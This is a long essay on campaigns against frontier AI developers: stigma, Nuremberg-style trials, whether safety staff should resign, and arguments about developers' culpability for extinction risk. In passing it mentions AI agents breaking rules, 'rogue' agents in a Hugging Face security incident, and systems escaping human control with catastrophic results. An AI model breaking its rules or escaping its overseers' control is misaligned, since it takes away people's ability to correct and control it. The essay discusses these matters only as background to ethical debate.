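Miller's plan depends on employees believing that the shame will end if they leave. Elmore has made that harder to believe by arguing for Nuremberg trials of AI developers. In a blog post, she imagined a disaster that turned the public against the industry, asked what would then happen to those responsible, and noted that defendants at Nuremberg had also pleaded that they broke no existing law. Her July 2026 interview with Robert Wright, listed in NonZero Newsletter (2026), included a segment on whether AI builders are "just following orders".

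Some readers took the reference to Nuremberg as a call for violence, because that tribunal sentenced people to hang. A defender replied that a trial is the alternative to violence, that a court might acquit, and that he wanted prosecutions under existing laws, such as those against reckless endangerment. A stronger, practical objection is that the prospect of a trial gives engineers a reason to stay and say nothing, since an engineer who leaves and announces that he knew the work might kill everyone gives prosecutors their best evidence. Another participant cited Sun Tzu and the strategist Thomas Schelling on the danger of leaving opponents no way to retreat. Campaigners who want both trials and whistleblowers would have to promise leniency to people who come forward.

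### What other movements show

Both sides appeal to history, and the same examples often support more than one conclusion.

| Example | Lesson drawn from it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Abolition of slavery | Stigma has been central to almost every successful moral movement (Miller) | Campaigners also sought laws, so it is hard to isolate the effect of stigma |
| Chemical weapons and landmines | Treaties work better when people find the weapon shameful (Miller) | The shame attached mainly to the weapons, not to the chemists and engineers |
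| Nuclear weapons | Stigma did not stop scientists from building them (a critic) | It may still have discouraged governments from using them |
| Veganism | Calling people murderers makes them ignore you (a critic) | Most people eat meat, but very few build frontier AI |
| Factory farming | Regulation has helped animals, while shaming farm workers has not (the same critic) | Governments may not regulate until the public disapproves |

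Miller's strongest examples are about practices. He writes that campaigners stigmatised slavery, landmines and the torture of animals, and he doubts that police or soldiers would enforce a ban on superintelligence unless they thought the ban was righteous. This is a good argument for making the work disgraceful, but a much weaker one for ostracising the workers. The critics who say "the work you're doing is evil" could accept nearly all of it.

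His main opponent in this part of the discussion came to think that the idea deserved more attention, but still objected that when a small group calls respected people evil, onlookers tend to decide that the unfamiliar side is in the wrong. Disapproval seems to deter people from eating meat in parts of India where most people are already vegetarian, but elsewhere it mostly harms vegetarians' reputation. *What are some criticisms of PauseAI* includes a similar complaint about campaigners who copy the climate movement, which could appeal to a scientific consensus that AI safety does not have.

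Miller replied that most people are already worried about AI but do not know that they are in the majority. His opponent had himself cited a survey in which 55 per cent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority and only 12 per cent disagreed. But few of that 55 per cent are likely to refuse to invite a cousin to dinner because she works at Google, which is much harder than agreeing with a pollster.

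The same opponent proposed condemning only the chief executives. He cited Constance Lytton, a campaigner for women's votes who described the policemen and prison guards she met as good people and blamed their leaders. The case against executives is stronger because they make the decisions and know at least as much about the risks as their staff, but they are also the least likely to resign.

Harsh campaigners might help even if they persuade nobody at the companies. Scholars of social movements call this the radical flank effect, in which an extreme group makes a moderate one look reasonable. Shapira said that Elmore made it easier for him to speak bluntly by going further than anyone else. Another participant reported a rough consensus among scholars that the effect is real, but had a low opinion of the field's standards. The effect also requires the public to tell the moderates from the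 radicals, which is difficult when the two groups have names as similar as PauseAI and PauseAI US.

### Who leaves first

Stigma affects people only if they care what the critics think. At an AI company, the employees who care are mostly those who already worry about safety, read the same forums as the critics and have friends in the campaigns. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, including 100 like this. If 30 of the 100 and nine of the other 900 quit out of shame, the company loses 30 per cent of its most cautious people and one per cent of everyone else.

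There is no good measurement of whether worried employees leave first, but the people known to have left over the danger fit that pattern. International Business Times' *AI Researcher Says He Left Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that Bilal Chughtai resigned because he feared AI could "kill us all". Jacob Coxon left Anthropic for similar reasons the week before. Because both men cited the danger, not shame, their resignations don't show that stigma works, only that worried people sometimes leave first without it. These cases may also be unrepresentative, since people who quit quietly for a better salary do not make the news.

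Yoshua Bengio's *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026) asks safety-minded staff to resign. They are the people most likely to listen, and they can leave without believing that their colleagues are bad people. Whether they should leave depends on what they achieve by staying.

Elmore thinks safety staff at AI companies achieve very little. In *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, she calls people "deluded" if they think they can change an AI company's aims from inside, and admits that she was a hypocrite for trying to do the same to effective altruism. Elsewhere she argues that such employees are quickly captured and then "rationalize together", and that meaningful technical safety research will come only after a halt. If she is right, a company that loses its safety staff loses little except an undeserved good reputation, and the departures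 would help the public see the company clearly.

The argument for staying at an AI company is that somebody has to test the models, notice when they misbehave and object before a release. During the dispute over PauseAI's split, one person asked a supporter of trials whether the year's alignment failures had ever made him regret having "discouraged so many safety people from working at frontier labs". Campaigners also use safety researchers' findings. In the comments on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a PauseAI Australia volunteer told one researcher that the group's meetings with politicians "could not work" without technical research to point to. But people can do some of that research at universities and nonprofits, so this is more a reason to stay in the field than to stay at OpenAI.

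However, only insiders can reveal what a company is planning, and some of the best evidence of 2026 depended on one employee having resigned and another having stayed. Coxon could accuse Anthropic freely because he had resigned. Evan Hubinger replied that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and his reply carried weight because he was still in charge of its alignment research. If everyone like Hubinger had already left, Anthropic could have dismissed Coxon as a disgruntled former employee.

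Employees can use "I can do more good from inside" to justify staying whatever the company does. One participant, who valued safety work at the companies but admired some of Elmore's bluntness, thought it reasonable to work at one if the job was almost entirely about safety, or if the employee had made a "detailed, concrete, public commitment" about how to use his influence. Such a commitment could name the conditions under which he would refuse to work or resign. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026, but its engineers can still make that promise themselves. Because the company needs many engineers, it would find it hard to carry on if enough of them kept the promise.

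## Does knowing the danger make developers culpable?

Campaigners who call developers reckless, urge their staff to resign or want executives prosecuted all assume that developers deserve blame. They seldom set out the whole argument, but most of them rely on the same five premises:

1. The company builds the system.
2. The company believes that the system may escape human control, with catastrophic results.
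3. The people exposed to this danger have not consented to it.
4. The company could stop.
5. No benefit justifies the risk.

If all five premises are true, the company knowingly puts everyone in grave danger without a good reason, which is recklessness. Critics dispute each one.

### Tigers and their owners

Some critics think that whenever campaigners warn of misaligned machines, they obscure the fact that companies such as OpenAI build them. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, argue that describing AI as an autonomous agent draws attention away from the people who decided how to build, secure and release it. In their view, talk of "rogue" agents in the Hugging Face attack made OpenAI's security failures look like unpredictable quirks of the software, when the incident raised ordinary questions of cybersecurity, product safety and corporate responsibility.

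*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that causes an accident. People may talk about the car's poor judgement when its developers or operators are responsible. They may also demand that a "rogue" chatbot be deleted as punishment, which likewise lets the humans in control escape blame.

Campaigners can reply that the difficulty of controlling AI is part of their case against developers. If a man keeps a tiger in a suburban garden and it mauls a neighbour, the tiger's choice to attack doesn't excuse him, because he knew what tigers are like. A developer that expects to lose control of a system and builds it anyway is reckless for the same reason. In *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*, a column about Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, MacInnes tells readers "don't blame AI" if it kills off humanity, because the culprits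 will be the people who rushed to build and promote it.

Ordinary people seem able to hold both an AI and its developer responsible for the same harm. In the experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants still held developers causally responsible when they thought the AI had played the leading part. Adding a developer to the story lowered the causal responsibility they assigned to the human user but hardly changed how they judged the AI. However, the researchers told participants what the developer had done. Luccioni and LaCroix have in mind people who read a news story about a rogue agent and may learn very little about the company behind it.

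The tiger's owner is to blame only because he knew, or ought to have known, that tigers are dangerous. If nobody could have foreseen what a machine would do, there may be what the philosopher Andreas Matthias called a responsibility gap. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) quotes his description of cases where "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* sets out a related argument by Robert Sparrow, that responsibility for what an autonomous agent does must lie with its developers, its user or the agent itself. Often the developers can't be responsible, because they do not control the agent, and if the user and the agent are not responsible either, nobody is.

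This argument does little to excuse a developer that foresaw the loss of control. OpenAI may have been unable to predict which rule its agents would break, but it could foresee that some of their behavior would be unpredictable, and it chose to run them. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Matthias thought society had to either ban such machines or accept that nobody would be responsible for what they did. Most of the campaigners would choose the ban.

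Luccioni and LaCroix cannot easily use the campaigners' reply, because they consider the fear of extinction inflated and think executives spread it as marketing. If executives do not believe their own warnings, they may be guilty of misleading the public and of ordinary carelessness over security, but they are not knowingly risking everyone's lives.

### What a developer has to believe

There is good evidence that many developers believe the warnings. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) rejects the idea that the leading executives might be unaware of the danger, because they have talked about it so often. MacInnes reports that Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems too capable for people to check unaided, wrote in September 2026 that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, the people with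 the most power to stop are also the most worried.

Critics can blame AI developers without sharing their fears. Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence* describes a hypothetical neighbour, Tom, an amateur chemist who says his latest experiment might help cure cancer but, by his own calculations, has a reasonable chance of blowing up the whole apartment complex. The writer, who doubts that AI will kill everyone, would call the police on Tom without checking his calculations and thinks AI companies deserve the same treatment.

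This is a good argument about blame. If Tom believes he may kill his neighbours and goes ahead, he shows how little he cares about their lives, even if his chemicals turn out to be harmless. It is a weaker argument for stopping him permanently. In the story, the police investigate before they confiscate his equipment, and they would presumably leave it alone if they found that the chemicals were harmless. Developers' fears can likewise justify an investigation and perhaps a temporary halt, but a permanent ban needs evidence that the danger is real.

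To blame developers for knowingly taking this risk, the campaigns need them to believe that their next model could take over the world, and most have not admitted to believing that. The executives who signed the 2023 extinction statement were warning about advanced future systems. A developer can fear superintelligence and still sincerely think that its next model is far too weak to take over. In that case, its fear of superintelligence does not make training that model reckless.

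That answer becomes less convincing as models become more capable, because the companies are aiming at superintelligence and nobody can say at what point the danger begins. Häggström quotes the technical report on GPT-4, in which OpenAI judged that the model was "probably not yet capable of" replicating itself and gathering resources on its own. OpenAI released the model, although it added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks".

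During the Manhattan Project, three physicists investigated whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, but they ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". The atmosphere did not ignite when the project tested its first bomb in July 1945, and we now know that it could not have. But the people who ordered the test did not know that, so the outcome does not excuse their decision.

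### Companies that deny the danger

Suppose two companies train identical models. One publishes its estimate that the work has a 10 per cent chance of ending in extinction, while the other calls such fears science fiction. If only a company that believes in the danger can be reckless, the second escapes the charge, and lawyers would advise their clients to say less. Companies would also have a reason to avoid tests whose results they might not like.

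We can close this loophole by asking what a company ought to have believed. By 2026 no frontier developer can claim it wasn't warned. A company that never looks for dangerous capabilities, or dismisses its critics without considering their arguments, is to blame for its own ignorance. The participants in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* seem to have agreed, since they judged a developer about the same whether it had ignored its test results for profit or had never run the tests. The two stories also differed in how independently the AI acted, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of what the developer knew.

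A developer may sincerely deny the danger. If it has studied the arguments and has good reasons for thinking the risk negligible, it is not reckless, and probably not even negligent, although it may be wrong. Outsiders can't directly observe what its executives believe, but they can ask whether it lets independent testers check its models and whether it can name a result that would change its mind. A company that does neither is avoiding evidence that could prove it wrong.

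Companies should get some credit for admitting the danger. A company that admits to a 10 per cent risk is in one way worse than one that denies it, because it is acting against its own judgement. But it has warned the people it endangers, and the writer in the Truthdig story could call the police only because Tom talked. If campaigners direct their anger only at companies that admit the danger, other companies will learn to keep quiet about it.

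### A taxi at a drawbridge

Knowing about a risk isn't enough for blame, because every driver knows she might kill someone. Häggström's main example is about when taking a known risk becomes blameworthy. You are in the back of a taxi with your two closest family members when a drawbridge ahead begins to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. You decline, and you would rightly call him reckless if he did it anyway.

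Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who in August 2025 was deciding whether to release GPT-5. Häggström thinks Altman has an even stronger duty of restraint because nobody knows the odds of an AI catastrophe, the stakes are vastly greater, and the driver, unlike Altman, asks his passengers.

He is right about the need to ask, and also about the unknown odds, provided that whoever creates a danger has to show that it is small, as he believes. But the greater stakes count both for and against taking the risk. Suppose one of the passengers is having a heart attack and the only hospital is across the bridge. A 1 per cent risk might then be well worth taking, and the passengers might beg the driver to jump. It is easy to say no in the taxi case because the jump saves only five minutes, so the case doesn't show whether the benefits of AI are large enough to justify the risk.

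OpenAI released GPT-5 shortly afterwards and humanity survived, but that does not prove the decision to release it was right. The entry on risk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a bridge with a 50 per cent chance of collapsing under a single heavy load. If someone sends the load across without reinforcing the bridge and the bridge holds, most people would still say the decision was wrong.

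Philosophers have found it hard to explain which risks we may impose on one another. Robert Nozick raised the problem in 1974, asking whether your right not to be killed comes with a right that nobody increase your chance of being killed, however slightly. If it does, nobody in your town may drive. But if you have no right against risk at all, anyone may play Russian roulette with your head as long as the gun does not go off. It is also hard to set a probability at which the right begins, because even stealing a penny violates someone's rights.

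The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that others may sometimes override it, for instance as part of a fair exchange. I may expose you to the risk of my driving because you may expose me to the risk of yours, and we both benefit from having cars in our society.

Frontier AI fits that bargain poorly. A nurse in Nairobi cannot expose Altman to any comparable danger. She gets something in return, since she may find AI useful and might one day have better medicines because of it. But she would die in a catastrophe just as surely as OpenAI's shareholders would, and she will receive very little of the money.

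Even a tiny risk looks serious when it threatens everyone. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people means 8,000 expected deaths, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He does not treat the figure as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd conclusions.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed that each of us has a "Faust parameter", the highest risk of extinction we would accept for the sake of continued AI development. His own is 2 per cent, partly because he hopes AI could save us from other threats. Häggström does not give his own figure, but he thinks the present risk is in double digits and far too high.

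He also warns against applying such a limit to one model at a time. If every release carried an independent 2 per cent chance of extinction, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98 to the power of 35, or about 49 per cent. The risks are probably not independent, since models built in similar ways are likely to share the same flaws. Still, a company that considers only its next model ignores the risk from its later models and its rivals' models.

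### Whether anyone could consent

The premise about consent is true, since nobody has asked the world's population whether it accepts the risk. But drivers also put pedestrians at risk without asking them. If endangering people required the agreement of every one of them, any one person could stop everyone else from driving.

Häggström accepts that demanding everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, and in *Full speed ahead!* asks instead for "consent from a solid majority of the world's population" before anyone builds superintelligence. This is more reasonable, but no existing institution could obtain that consent. Voters in the United States, where most of the companies are, cannot consent on behalf of people in Kenya. A majority could also overrule a frightened minority, as majorities do when a country builds nuclear power stations.

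A company does not necessarily do wrong by imposing a risk without consent. But people who cannot refuse a risk depend entirely on the judgement of those who can. *Ethical risk for AI* (Douglas, Lacey and Howard, 2025) describes this dependence as a danger of domination, because the people who make decisions about an AI system can affect others who have no say. The paper holds the decision-makers ethically responsible for the risks they impose.

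A regulator that answers to voters would give many more people a say, so the complaint about consent applies most strongly to companies that lobby against such a regulator.

### Russian roulette or risky surgery

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work helped make human extinction a serious academic subject, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that the benefits of superintelligence could justify an enormous risk. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them.

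His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

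which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

This result depends on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people only 20 more years, the same calculation would put the limit at 33 per cent. The model also leaves out the option of waiting, which most of the campaigners want. When Bostrom allows safety to improve over time, the best delay is often a few years. In many of the cases he considers, he would have developers move quickly until they could build superintelligence, then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

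His own daily figure implies about 62 million deaths a year, or nearly 0.8 per cent of 8 billion people. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, a one-year delay would save lives overall if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. This test is crude because it ignores how many years of life each person would lose, but it shows why the case for delay depends so much on whether developers would use the time well.

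Bostrom's patient chooses the operation for himself, and nobody else dies if it fails, whereas a developer would be risking the lives of 8 billion people, most of whom have never heard of that developer. Häggström complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent", and suspects that most people would refuse even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand-year life. He may be wrong, but nobody has the right to assume that people would accept.

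The model also leaves out people not yet born, as Bostrom acknowledges, and averages can hide large differences between people. An 85-year-old with a failing heart has little to lose from a gamble that could take 75 years of life from a child. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reply that appears to be Bostrom's describes this focus on people now alive as one part of a moral view, not the position he would endorse "all-things-considered".

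He does show that "no benefit justifies the risk" is too strong, but campaigners don't need that claim. They need only say that developers could get most of the benefit later, at much lower risk, and are choosing not to wait. A surgeon who operates tonight, when the patient could safely wait a year for a much less dangerous method, is reckless no matter how much good the operation might do. A developer can answer by showing that waiting would not make AI safer, or by arguing that its rivals would not wait.

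### Many hands on the same machine

Nothing physically prevents a developer from stopping, and Anthropic has already delayed a training run by six weeks. Racing against competitors excuses a developer for continuing only if stopping would be useless or harmful.

Häggström thinks the companies keep going because their leaders assume that someone else will build the technology anyway, believe that their own company should get there first, trust themselves to handle the danger, and respond to the market. He stresses that explaining this behaviour does not excuse it. He compares developers who carry on because others will, and because it pays, to a player who always betrays the other in a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if they both betray than if they both cooperate.

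Good intentions can make a race worse. According to Häggström, DeepMind's founders wanted to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit. OpenAI's founders had a similar ideal but distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and then xAI distrusted OpenAI. People who feared that the wrong company would win kept founding competitors. At most one of the four companies can be the safest, but all except the most careless can truthfully say that another is worse.

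Blame is hard to assign because so many companies are involved. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a harm, each may seem to have done too little to be blamed for it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises a similar worry, that responsibility for autonomous AI agents may become so diffuse "as to lose its bite".

In a hypothetical case, five companies together create a 10 per cent risk of extinction. If any one of them left, the other four would take over its chips, staff and customers so quickly that the risk would stay the same. Each company can truthfully say that leaving would save nobody. But together they are responsible for 800 million expected deaths, and if we blamed each company only for the difference it made, we could not blame any of them for those deaths.

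A company can be blamed for knowingly taking part in something dangerous, even if the harm would have happened without it. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin doubts that the public would be calmed if Anthropic said "our relative contribution to the omnicide was low". Public anger is not a moral argument, but it reflects a sensible rule. If five men push a boulder towards a house and any four could have managed it, all five are to blame.

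### If not us, someone worse

A careful developer can better defend itself by arguing that its departure would increase the danger. In an example with invented figures, the world's population is again 8 billion and the total risk of extinction is again 10 per cent, but this time one company's departure would change the risk.

| What the company does | Risk of extinction | Expected deaths | Effect of leaving |
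|---|---|---|---|
| Stays | 10% | 800 million | – |
| Leaves, and the race slows | 9.5% | 760 million | Saves 40 million expected lives |
| Leaves, and worse rivals take its place | 11% | 880 million | Costs 80 million expected lives |

Small changes in the risk matter enormously here, and whether leaving saves lives or costs them depends on facts that people can at least investigate:

- **How much the company speeds up the others.** If rivals copy its discoveries and hurry to match its products, its departure would give everyone more time.
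- **Who would get its staff and chips.** A company that closes and lets its best engineers join a more careless rival may do more harm than one that moves them into safety research.
- **How much safer its own models are.** Good intentions do not lower the risk unless its methods work better than its rivals' methods.
- **Whether its influence depends on staying.** It may be able to win better laws or spread better practices only while it is near the front.
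- **How other people would react.** A company that gave up a fortune because its product might kill everyone could frighten governments into acting.

Nobody has measured well how much a halt by leading developers would delay artificial general intelligence. In an online argument about Anthropic, one participant thought that if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped, the rest of the world could plausibly take five to ten more years to build it. Scher and colleagues estimated that a halt by the whole United States would delay it by only about six months. One leading company's departure might well slow the race if the longer estimate is right, but probably wouldn't slow it much if the shorter one is.

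A company that cannot tell which of the two outcomes is more likely can still work out how sure it needs to be before leaving. In this example, leaving could cause twice as many deaths as it could prevent, so a company that cares only about expected lives should leave if it is more than two-thirds confident that the race would slow. But executives and employees who stand to make fortunes by staying have a strong incentive to believe the argument for staying, so someone without shares in the company should check its estimate.

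Even if the argument that "someone worse would win" justifies staying in the race, it justifies only what the race requires. MacInnes reports that Anthropic had refused to give its model Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release. If the report is correct, the company needs to explain why competition made skipping that safety check necessary.

### Blame when leaving would cost lives

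People who judge acts only by their consequences would excuse the company if leaving the field would cause 80 million more expected deaths and it had good reason to think so. Non-consequentialists, who think some acts are wrong even when they lead to a better result, may blame it even then. They may say that the company has no right to endanger 8 billion people, and that any danger its rivals would create is their own wrongdoing.

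In the online argument, a critic of Anthropic compared the company to an assassin, arguing that if several people are planning to murder Bob, you still may not murder him yourself, even by a method slightly less likely to work. A defender answered that Anthropic does not intend to kill anyone, and that a surgeon may perform a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise die. The critic replied that the surgeon needs the patient's consent. The defender was right about intention, so recklessness is a fairer charge than murder, but the critic was right that the surgeon needs consent.

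In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described a closer parallel. George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but badly needs work, is offered a job developing them. If he turns it down, a more enthusiastic man will take it and make faster progress. Williams thought it far from obvious that George should accept, because each of us is especially responsible for what we do ourselves.

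George's refusal is easier to admire than one that would lead to 80 million more expected deaths. At that scale, a company that leaves mainly to avoid doing wrong itself may seem self-indulgent, and many non-consequentialists allow exceptions to their rules when disaster threatens. So the second case in the table should at least reduce the blame. Campaigners who would condemn the company anyway should admit that their demand might make extinction more likely.

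The campaigns' better answer is that developers have choices besides leaving and racing. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, a company that stays can still ask governments to stop everyone, and asking would not give a worse developer the lead.

### A promise to stop if the others do

Several campaigns have asked developers to promise to stop if their rivals do. Developers would give up little by making this promise, so refusing would be damaging, because a company that would continue even if all its rivals stopped must have some reason for racing other than competition.

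A promise to stop when other developers do would not fully answer the charge, because the company would still be imposing the risk in the meantime without consent. A man who shoots into a crowd along with several others does not become innocent by offering to stop when they do. The promise would show someone who accepts the race defence that the company is sincere, but it would make no difference to someone who thinks imposing the risk is wrong whatever other developers do.

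How much a company's promise to stop shows depends on its terms. A promise to stop once "everyone" has stopped may never take effect, because one obscure laboratory could carry on. A serious promise would name the companies that have to agree, define what they must stop doing and let inspectors check. It could also commit a company to slowing down as its rivals do, instead of waiting for all of them to halt.

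Staff at rival AI companies already want to pace AI development, as their July 2026 letter showed. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that such agreement was striking in an industry with "many bitter rivalries". Their agreement makes it harder for an executive to claim that nobody at a rival company would be willing to discuss pacing.

Precise public promises would also make it easier to decide whom to blame. At present every developer can blame the others. If four of the five imagined companies had promised to stop as soon as the fifth agreed, everyone would know which company was keeping the race going, and that company could no longer say that its refusal made no difference.
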